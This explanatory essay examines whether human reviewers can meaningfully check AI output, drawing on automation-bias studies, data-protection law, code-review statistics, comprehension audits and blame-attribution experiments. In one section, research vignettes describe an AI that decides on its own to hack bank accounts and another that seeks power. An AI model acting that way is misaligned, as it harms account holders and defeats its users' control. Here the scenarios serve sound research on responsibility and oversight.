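Advice can raise overall accuracy while also persuading some people to abandon right answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin conditions, for a total of 736 decisions. Physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw an AI system's answer and the texts it cited, and judged whether each text supported that answer. After that, they could keep or change their original choice. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

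The study uses two reliance rates:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the physician switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the physician kept the right answer.

An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always followed the AI's advice would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse.

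In 171 cases, the physician was wrong and the AI was right. Physicians switched to the AI's answer in 110 of these, a relative AI reliance of 64.3%. In the 48 cases where the physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 31, a relative self-reliance of 64.6%, so they were not just obeying the AI.

However, their resistance to wrong advice depended heavily on whether they thought the cited texts supported it. When they thought none did, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23 (34.8%). Apparent support was useful when the AI was right, as relative AI reliance was 76.9% with it and 34.0% without it.

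These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already doubted their own answer might have judged the citation more generously, and that doubt would then explain both the rating and the switch. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the result is imprecise and observational. If the result holds up, opening a cited source is not always enough to catch a bad citation. The physicians had the texts in front of them, with relevant sentences highlighted, and some still mistook a passage on the right topic for one that supported the answer.

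### A trial in which harm was rare

Other evidence is more reassuring. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, asked eight pathologists to diagnose 658 cases twice, once with an AI system and once without, four weeks apart. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with the AI, and all eight pathologists improved. A pathologist who had been right alone adopted a wrong answer in only 12 of the 5,264 diagnoses made with the AI.

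Harm was rare mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. It gave a wrong answer in 120 of the 5,264 diagnoses, and in 93 of those the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it. That is weak evidence of blind obedience, because the pathologists had also been wrong without the AI in 81 of the 93. Across all 120, they were right 34 times alone and 26 times with the AI, a net loss of eight correct diagnoses.

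The trial's figures also make it possible to calculate the two reliance rates:

| | Skin conditions (Chanda and colleagues) | Lung pathology (Guo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| How often the AI was wrong | 92 of 736 (12.5%) | 120 of 5,264 (2.3%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 473 of 797 (59.3%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 22 of 34 (64.7%) |

The close match in self-reliance is partly luck, because there were few cases. The pathologists also made their unaided diagnoses in a separate session, so some changes of mind may have had nothing to do with the AI. The pathologists received less wrong advice, but there is no sign that they were better at resisting it. An employer whose reviewers are bad at catching errors can therefore have a good safety record for years, as long as the model is accurate, and discover the problem only after the vendor changes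 the model or staff start using it for harder tasks.

AI assistance has also done well in large screening trials. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, in which two people read each mammogram. The reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common than with standard reading, which suggests that readers were not missing many cancers because the AI did not flag them.

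People can also rely on AI too little, so a reviewer who often overrules a model is not necessarily a good one. In a trial with 50 physicians, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on difficult diagnostic cases. Physicians who could use it scored 76%, about the same as the 74% for physicians who could not. The trial did not establish why access to GPT-4 helped so little, but the physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions.

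### Which errors people notice

Medical images are very different from office documents. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task closer to office work. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted errors like those that language models had made in an earlier project:

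| Planted error | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| A wrong number, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or category in the table | About 77% |
| A number that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

Deciding by coin toss whether to accept each figure would have caught half of the rule-based errors, but it would also have rejected half of the correct figures. The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so the difficulty was understanding and applying them. The study had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it cannot show how many of these errors people missed because of the AI.

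People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the correct figures. But starting with three wrong figures instead of three right ones had no clear effect on how people judged the rest. Three examples may be too few to change how much trust people bring to a task.

### What makes people check more carefully

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When these people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often than the control group did, so they were more discerning, not just more suspicious. But they got only 45.5% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was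 wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to solve without it.

The experiment introduced the money and the feedback together, so it cannot show which helped. Money alone has had weaker effects in other studies. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of their workers and found no meaningful improvement. In one of the film experiments, participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among those with access to AI, this raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16%, and the share of questions they declined to answer from 2% to 8%.

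Feedback seems more promising than money because it shows people that the model is sometimes wrong. Many office reviewers probably get no feedback, since nobody finds the errors they missed until one causes trouble.

Accountability can help people catch errors, depending on what they have to answer for. In an experiment published in 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. A manager who has to answer only for meeting deadlines has less reason to check a model's work.

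Deadlines reduce accuracy with or without AI. When Shaw and Nave imposed a 30-second limit on a puzzle, the accuracy of people working without a chatbot fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). A city that sets impossible deadlines could therefore weaken its reviews even if its staff trusted the model no more than before.

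The effort of correcting an error also affects how often people catch one. In Beck and colleagues' study, some workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other workers did, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower. An approval system that requires a written justification to send a report back, but only one click to accept it, could similarly discourage reviewers from rejecting reports.

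The 2023 mammography study found that expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it, and general training about AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but an employer cannot assume that a course will make its staff good at spotting errors.

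People's own skills may also fade when they use AI regularly. At four Polish centres, experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths called adenomas in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI before it came into routine use, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The comparison covered only the three months before and the three months after, and it was not randomized, so something else may have caused the drop.

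Explanations are most useful when they make an answer easier to check. A mark on a mammogram directs the radiologist to a spot that takes seconds to inspect. Checking a fluent argument can take as much thought as working out the answer. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why AI assistance has done better in screening than in open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested the idea. But explanations can also increase trust in right and wrong answers alike. Chanda and colleagues mention research in which even random citations increased people's trust in a model's answers.

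Another possible remedy is to make reviewers choose their own answer before they see the AI's. The physicians in the study of skin conditions did this and still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of 48 cases. Since all of them chose first, the study cannot show whether doing so helped.

Even if deciding before seeing the model's answer doesn't prevent errors, a record of the reviewer's first answer can show whether they would have made the error alone. Applying Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's distinction between avoidable and inevitable errors requires knowing this. A manager can't write a whole report before reviewing one, but before looking at the model's evidence, they could list the most important claims and the evidence each would need.

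### What to expect of the manager

None of these experiments tested a manager with a long report, and at least two told participants not to look things up. Chanda and colleagues' physicians were not supposed to consult textbooks or colleagues, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. Such experiments measure how well people detect errors by reading and thinking. Looking up a study is a different task that takes little insight, because the reviewer only has to pick the main citations and search for each one. Low catch rates in the laboratory can therefore excuse a reviewer for missing an error while reading, but they are a poor excuse for not looking up the main citations.

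In the rent-subsidy case, even a careful reader would probably not notice in six minutes that a study with a plausible title and authors was invented. It would be unfair to blame the manager for not noticing, though the manager may be to blame for not looking up the main sources when there was time. If the vendor or the city had said that the software checked citations, they had partly encouraged this omission.

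A different standard would be appropriate if the study were real but the report had counted the wrong households as subsidised because the model misapplied the city's rules. Only 31% of reviewers caught similar errors. It would be harsh to blame a manager who knew nothing about housing policy for missing this one, unless the manager should have asked someone who knew the rules.

The low catch rates also weaken the city's defence. Psychologists have warned about automation bias for decades, so a city that gives its staff a writing tool can foresee that reviewers will miss some of the tool's errors. If the city left an available citation checker off, it relied on the manager to do by hand what the software could have done every time.

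## Telling a real review from a rubber stamp

The city relied on the manager to catch errors its software missed, so an investigator has to find out whether the manager could have caught them. A rubber-stamp review is formal human approval with no real chance or attempt to find errors. The chance depends mostly on the employer and the attempt on the reviewer, so an inquiry that looks only at what the reviewer did can miss the employer's part in the problem.

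### What a reviewer needs

A real review requires time, information, competence, authority and freedom to disagree. In the rent-subsidy case, documents can show at least part of this:

| Condition | What the manager needed | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to read the report and look up its main sources | The approval queue and the manager's calendar |
| Information | The sources, and the fact that a model wrote most of the text | What the analyst sent |
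| Competence | Some knowledge of housing policy and of how models fail | Training records |
| Authority | The power to send the report back | The job description and the approval software |
| Freedom to disagree | No penalty for causing a delay | What happened to people who rejected reports before |

A review that fails even one condition can be worthless. For example, a housing expert with a free afternoon and full authority still cannot check a claim if the report gives no source for it.

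The person who submits the work controls much of the information the reviewer gets. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners about pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague reviews before they join a project. Respondents wanted AI-written changes to come with a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and an identifiable person who would answer questions and look after the code later. They did not object to AI-written changes in themselves. If these things are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, and Rahman and colleagues call this extra work "reviewability debt". The survey records what people say they do, which may differ from what they do when busy. The analyst's PDF came without the drafts or any mention of AI, so it would have left the manager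 with much of this extra work.

### What counts as human involvement in law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan or a social benefit. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), EU guidelines from 2017 require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review", so a company can't avoid the rule by having an employee just click "approve" at the end.

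SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, scores people and leaves the lending decisions to banks. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Having a person at the bank therefore doesn't necessarily take the process outside the EU's rule on automated decisions.

It can be hard to tell from the figures how strongly someone relied on a score. A loan officer who refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores may be following the score automatically, or may have read every file and usually agreed with it. An investigator would need to know what else the officer looked at, and whether the bank would have let them approve a loan despite a low score.

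The UK replaced its version of the rule on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Companies may now make most of their significant decisions about people automatically if they tell people about them and let them object, ask for a human to step in, and contest the result. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The law still treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", so a company whose reviewers only rubber-stamp decisions must still provide the safeguards.

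The most detailed test comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO. Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a human reviewer should:

- assess the decision while it can still change, before it affects anyone;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
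- consider the data and other factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should give every decision about a person a real review. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. The organisation should also record how the human took part.

These are good criteria, but the ICO applies them generously. In one example from its guidance, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement without saying how long the manager spent on the data or whether they had ever decided against a warning.

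The ICO's audit checklist, *Human review*, fills some of this gap. In it, the ICO tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, make them independent enough to influence senior decisions, and log every override with the reason for it. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) mentioned evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The guidance may still change. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

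The EU AI Act, by contrast, regulates the system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and override the output. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that the Act does not specify well how much these people must understand. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum review time, although "support" could arguably include enough time to do the job.

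None of these rules would cover the manager's review of the rent-subsidy report. The GDPR and its UK counterpart apply to decisions about particular people, and the report was about a whole programme.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

A recent dispute shows why the ICO wants a record of the human's part. On 24 August 2026, the French data protection regulator, CNIL, announced in *Automated decisions* (2026) that its Dutch counterpart had fined Uber €824.99 million. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, which covered incidents between 2018 and 2022.

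The Dutch regulator found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. Blocked drivers lost their income from Uber.

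Uber has appealed. In a news report carried by Euronext, the company said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation.

The regulator found that the decisions were fully automated, so it did not have to judge whether a review was good enough. But the disagreement over permanent deactivations is partly about whether a review took place, and good records could settle that. If employees did review these cases, we would expect a log with names, times and reasons, and at least a few drivers whom a reviewer decided to keep.

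### Review time and workload

Review time is easy to measure, and a very short time can show that a full review was impossible. If the rent-subsidy report has 6,000 words and the manager reads 240 words a minute, reading it takes 25 minutes. In six minutes, the manager could have read at most 1,440 words, less than a quarter of it.

A long review time shows much less than a short one, because the reviewer may have left the file open over lunch. The elapsed time between first review and acceptance is even less informative. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company and found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to final acceptance. The number of review rounds did not rise, which suggests that the extra time was not due to extra care. He, Agarwal and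 colleagues think that work was piling up because people could write code faster than their colleagues could review it.

A reviewer's workload is often a better sign of whether the reviews are real than the time spent on one document. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, and the median respondent reported reviewing for 6–10 hours a week. Someone with eight hours for 40 changes can spend 12 minutes on each. If the number of changes doubles and the hours stay the same, that falls to six minutes.

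The same calculation helps the manager. Sixty documents in an eight-hour day leave only eight minutes for each, even with no breaks, meetings or other work. If the manager did have sixty to approve, the six minutes they spent on the report were close to the most the city had allowed.

### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the share of all outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects. We can learn little from it unless we also know how often the model is wrong.

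Suppose a model errs in 5% of its outputs and reviewers change 1%. In 1,000 outputs, there are 50 errors and 10 changes. Even if every change corrected an error, the reviewers caught only 10 of the 50, or a fifth. In general:

catch rate ≤ override rate / error rate

The true catch rate is often below this limit, because reviewers also change things that were right. If four of the ten changes were made to outputs that were already right, the reviewers caught six of the 50 errors, or 12%. The ICO recommends logging reviewers' reasons, which would help an investigator separate corrections from matters of taste.

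A higher override rate does not necessarily mean better review. If a model gets 5% of its outputs wrong, a reviewer who rejects 5% at random will match the model's error rate but catch only about 5% of the errors.

The error rate is usually an estimate too. Suppose an independent expert checks 200 outputs and finds 10 errors. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 9%. If reviewers override 1% of outputs, the upper limit on their catch rate could be anywhere from 11% to 37%. Even 37% would refute a claim that reviewers catch most errors.

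The expert also has to check the outputs that reached the reviewer. If analysts had already removed four fifths of the model's errors, only 1% of the reports that reached the manager would contain one, and a manager who changed 1% of them might be catching every remaining error.

### One company's silent approvals

The company that He and colleagues studied is a well-documented case of large-scale approval. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of accepted pull requests within a year, and by April 2026 they roughly had. The company's total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, partly because more people were submitting them. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

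The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at around half. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests.

These percentages hide how much the total had grown. If the starting shares also held in early 2025, the numbers for every 100 pull requests at that time would be roughly:

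| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

So reviewers as a group commented on more pull requests than before. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

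Many of the extra approvals at this company probably involved little checking. A careful reviewer may approve a pull request without comment because they found nothing to say, but the median pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines, which should have given reviewers more to comment on.

### What comments can hide

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in 2,135 repositories of open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. In early 2024, human reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the rest.

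The share of pull requests that received a human review changed much less. It stayed near 80% for pull requests without signs of AI use and was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by their number of regular contributors instead of pull requests. The lowest rates were for 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests in a quarter. In March 2026, humans reviewed only 24% of their pull requests.

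Comments per line can fall for harmless reasons. The count included automatically generated files, which reviewers normally don't comment on, and longer changes do not always need more discussion. The decline among pull requests without signs of AI use is also hard to interpret, because many people use AI without leaving a trace. The figures justify a closer look at how projects review code, but they do not measure how much reviewers understood.

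Reviewers may also be commenting on different things. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% said they had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. One comment that a change solves the wrong problem can be worth more than twenty about variable names, so reviews could improve even as the number of comments falls. But developers also told Newman and colleagues that the growing volume could lead to shallow or skipped reviews.

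The number of comments is becoming a worse indicator of a real review, because some reviewers now use AI to write them. An employer that rewarded commenting would probably get more comments but learn very little about whether anyone had read the code.

### Why did the revert rate stay flat?

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of all the company's pull requests than before, whereas one might expect more of them if its reviews had become worse. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same project than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, because if a large share of the new code had been unusable, somebody would have had to remove it.

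The silent approvals may not have been careful. Automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people missed, or people may have used AI for safer changes. It may also be that human reviews never caught many serious errors, in which case losing some of those reviews would make little difference.

Reverts also miss many problems. Someone has to notice a fault before they can undo the change, and a security hole or a confusing design may go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues acknowledge that neither reverts nor follow-up fixes capture all defects, incidents or maintenance problems. Less reassuringly, they estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or for new ones in AI-written code.

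Even if the revert share stays constant, the company has about three times as many reverts to deal with when the number of pull requests triples. The comparison of AI-written changes with others also needs careful interpretation, because it measured whether a change was itself a revert, not whether someone later reverted it.

For an investigator, the most important limitation is that a company-wide average can't show whether a particular approval followed a real review. If a reviewer approved a faulty change in four seconds, the fact that most of their colleagues' changes worked is no evidence that the reviewer read this one.

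### Planting errors

An organisation can measure the catch rate directly by inserting known errors and counting how many its reviewers find. The ICO's audit checklist suggests a similar test, "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to check whether reviewers' input is meaningful.

Suppose a city plants 20 errors and its reviewers find six. The catch rate is 30%, but with so few errors, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. Finding 60 of 200 would give the same rate with a narrower interval, about 24% to 37%.

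The result can also help estimate how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they caught nine real errors in the same period and their catch rate was 30%, there were probably about 30 in total, and they missed about 21. At the ends of the wider interval, the total could be as low as 17 or as high as 76. This estimate assumes that the real errors were about as hard to find as the planted ones.

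It is often doubtful that reviewers catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones. In the emissions study by Beck and colleagues, reviewers caught 82% of wrong numbers but only 31% of violations of the counting rules. A test that planted equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of about 57%. If nine in ten of the model's real errors broke the rules, reviewers would catch only about 36% of its real errors. The planted errors should therefore resemble the model's real ones, and the organisation should report the catch rate for each type.

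Planted errors can mislead in other ways. Reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, especially if errors suddenly become common. A reviewer who rejects every document will catch every planted error, so the test has to include sound documents and count how many of them the reviewer rejects. The city also needs a reliable way to remove planted errors that reviewers miss, so that it doesn't publish a false citation it inserted itself.

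### Comprehension audits

A reviewer may catch many small errors without understanding what they are approving. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly with "comprehension audits", in which the people responsible for a piece of work have to explain it to independent experts. The audits would take place at the companies that build the most advanced AI models, which report that AI already writes at least 75% of their new code. No AI company has piloted the idea yet.

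The auditors pick substantial pieces of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. They choose some at random, and others because they are important or because something suggests nobody looked at them closely. They study the code, results and decision records before telling the team that its work was chosen, and then schedule a meeting at short notice.

The meeting resembles a doctoral oral exam and might last up to 90 minutes. The team can use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work. The auditors ask about the design, the software's behavior, the process, the main findings and the analysis of the results. At least one team member has to answer adequately on each important aspect.

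An invented example in the paper shows why follow-up questions matter. A team builds a tool that runs experiments and automatically promotes the model version with the best score. The team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens if a run stops early, the leader says the tool excludes that run. A colleague opens the code and finds that the tool instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails the audit, even though a colleague had reviewed every pull request and the automated tests had passed.

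A team does not fail for errors of judgment if it understands what it did. In another invented example, an engineer reran a test after a strange result and gave a poor justification for ignoring the first run. The team passes with recommendations because the engineer could explain what had happened and recognised the weakness under questioning. The distinction is sensible, but it means a pass does not show that the work is correct.

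The three grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. A pass requires no action, while a conditional pass sets a deadline for improvement. After a failure, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem and shown that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the unit could lose its permission to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

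### How many audits are enough?

The number of audits depends on how common failures are. If a share p of randomly chosen audits would end in failure, the chance that n audits all end without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have at least a probability d of seeing one failure, the auditors need:

n ≥ ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − p)

Rounding up gives the figures that Bodkin and colleagues report:

| Failure rate | 50% chance of detection | 90% chance | 99% chance |
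|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If 25% of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 audits a quarter would almost certainly find at least one failure. The audits are much worse at showing that everything is fine, because a company with a 10% failure rate would still have a 17% chance of passing all 17.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but they may not be, because one overworked team can produce many of them. The failure rate in the table is the share of audits that find a failure, which could be lower than the share of work that nobody understands. If nobody understood a quarter of the work but the auditors noticed only 70% of such cases, they would need 24 audits instead of 17 for a 99% chance of catching at least one.

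Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over about three months. Two auditors would spend roughly 1,000 hours on them in total, and the company's staff about 150 hours, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. They would count the pilot as a success only if, among other things, the auditors agreed on at least 90% of their ratings before discussing them. Agreement matters because a company will reasonably refuse to delay a release if two experts cannot agree on whether the team understands its own work.

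### Objections to the audits

Bodkin and colleagues say the audits do not require a full understanding of modern AI models, which arguably nobody has. Teams have to know their own code and design thoroughly and be familiar with their results, but they need not explain a model's behavior beyond what the field already knows.

People could also study just before the meeting. The short notice and the follow-up questions make this harder, and the auditors look for documents that show what the team understood when it approved the work. The documents seem to be the most important safeguard, because an engineer can learn a lot in two days and may later forget which parts were new.

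The auditors may not be independent. A company that pays them or controls their access can penalize them for reporting a failure. The strongest remedy Bodkin and colleagues propose is mandatory external audits by auditors the company does not choose, but this would need new regulation. Until then, an audit that delays a profitable release would be a good test of the auditors' independence.

To avoid creating scapegoats, the proposal bars companies from disciplining people who fail or counting the failure against them in performance reviews. This would help, though colleagues would still know whose answer stopped the release.

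Some researchers and companies want AI to review AI-written work without any human inspection. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this to be safe. Reverts and similar statistics cannot establish its safety, for the reasons above. But Bodkin and colleagues go too far in calling approval without comprehension "meaningless", because a reviewer who understands little of a report can still discover that one of its sources does not exist.

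The audits test whether somebody on the team understands the work, so they are less suited to judging one reviewer. If the analyst could explain the whole rent-subsidy report and the manager could explain none of it, the two might still pass as a team. An investigator would have to question the manager separately, starting with what the manager had checked before clicking "approve".

### Checking the manager's earlier approvals

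The manager may not remember one six-minute review, but the city can examine the manager's other reviews. Suppose the manager approved 398 reports over the past year and sent back two. An independent expert checks a random 100 of the approved reports and finds a false citation in eight. At that rate, about 32 of the 398 would contain one. Even if both rejected reports also had false citations, the manager caught at most two of about 34, or 6%.

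That would be strong evidence that the manager's reviews did not work, but not that the manager was lazy. The city should do the same calculation for other managers with similar workloads. If they also caught almost no false citations, the fault probably lies in how the city organised its reviews. If they caught a third, this manager has more to explain.

Planting errors now would be a poor substitute for this check. Everyone at the city has heard about the invented study, so its managers will probably look up citations more carefully than ever for the next few months.

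## How people assign blame and credit between humans and AI

Comparing the manager with colleagues would show how well the manager reviewed, but someone would still have to decide how much blame the manager deserves. In experiments, people's judgments of blame shift with details that should matter little, such as how many parties a description names. An investigator who knows this can check a first impression against the evidence before choosing the reference conduct, on which every calculated share depends.

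### A lending team breaks the rules

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. One member was human, and the other was either a second human or an AI system. An audit found the team responsible for a violation, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing in the story showed which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

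The human received about 10 more points on average when the partner was an AI than when it was another human, with differences ranging from 7 to 13. This held whether participants imagined themselves or someone else in the job, and whether the team had falsified financial information or only mixed up file numbers.

In the first experiment, participants who imagined working with an AI blamed it slightly more than themselves, giving it 52 of the 100 points and taking 48. Those who imagined working with a colleague gave the colleague 59. Opinions varied more about the AI teams, so an individual investigator may blame the human more than the AI.

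Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy. On this account, people see an AI as bound by its instructions and assigned role, so they treat the human as the one who could have questioned the result. In the second experiment, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for about 44% of the shift. But participants gave these ratings after assigning responsibility, and some may have adjusted them to fit that judgment.

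Two other explanations had less support. People paired with an AI did not feel a greater threat to their self-worth, so they were probably not taking the blame to prove their value. They thought an AI had less of a mind than a colleague, but how much of a mind they saw in their partner did not predict how they divided responsibility.

Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their four experiments, which would have committed them to their hypotheses and analysis in advance. All four experiments produced the same result, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. But they used imagined loan cases in which nobody's job was at risk, and real loan officers might defend themselves more strongly.

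Blaming the human more is not clearly a mistake, although Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the right answer because the story gave no reason to blame either member. Employees can often overrule software, so it is reasonable to guess that the human had more control. That guess becomes unfair if an investigator sticks to it after learning that the employee had no authority to change the result.

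### When the human and the AI swap roles

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found what looks like the opposite. In their basic story, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. Fifty participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100. The AI averaged 78 for blame and 80 for causing the losses, while the user averaged 45 and 42.

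In later experiments, Carro and Lagnado changed who chose the crime and then swapped the roles:

| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

The human received 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI for playing the same part. Some of this gap may come from differences between the samples, because Carro and Lagnado recruited the groups for the swapped stories separately. Participants may also have found it odd for an AI to give a person orders.

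In another version, the AI chose both the goal and the means because it had decided to seek power. The user chose neither, but participants still gave the user an average blame rating of 49. They may have thought that anyone who uses such a system should monitor it, or people may assign some blame to anyone a questionnaire asks about.

Participants blamed the user less when the story involved more parties. When Carro and Lagnado introduced a developer who had skipped security tests, participants rated the developer about as much a cause of the losses as the AI. Ratings of the user fell, but ratings of the AI hardly changed. When the story instead split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, average blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28.

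The user did the same thing in both stories. An incident report that lists every component of the city's writing tool could therefore make the analyst seem less to blame than one that mentions only "the analyst and the AI".

### Why the results point in different directions

Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human who had an AI partner with a human who had a human partner, while Carro and Lagnado compared the human and the AI within one case. An AI can therefore receive most of the blame, and its human partner can still receive more than they would have with a human colleague.

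Participants also knew more in the hacking stories, where it was clear who had decided to break the law. In the loan stories, they had to guess who had done what, so they relied on assumptions about roles. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed whoever had violated a norm, with no difference between humans and machines. That fits the basic hacking story but not the swapped ones, where humans got more blame for the same conduct.

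The AI's described role matters too. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, gave 300 adults one of three accounts of a legal recommendation that had given too little weight to mitigating information. On a seven-point scale, responsibility moved from the human reviewer to the AI as the AI's role grew:

| The AI's role | Human reviewer | AI |
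|---|---|---|
| Finds and organises documents | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Drafts a recommendation that the human can inspect and change | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Does most of the analysis, while the human checks for obvious procedural errors | 3.9 | 4.8 |

The stories changed the AI's tasks, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene together, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. If the reviewer's authority mattered, the participants were applying something like the control standard. But this tendency might also benefit a reviewer who could have done more and chose to check only for obvious errors.

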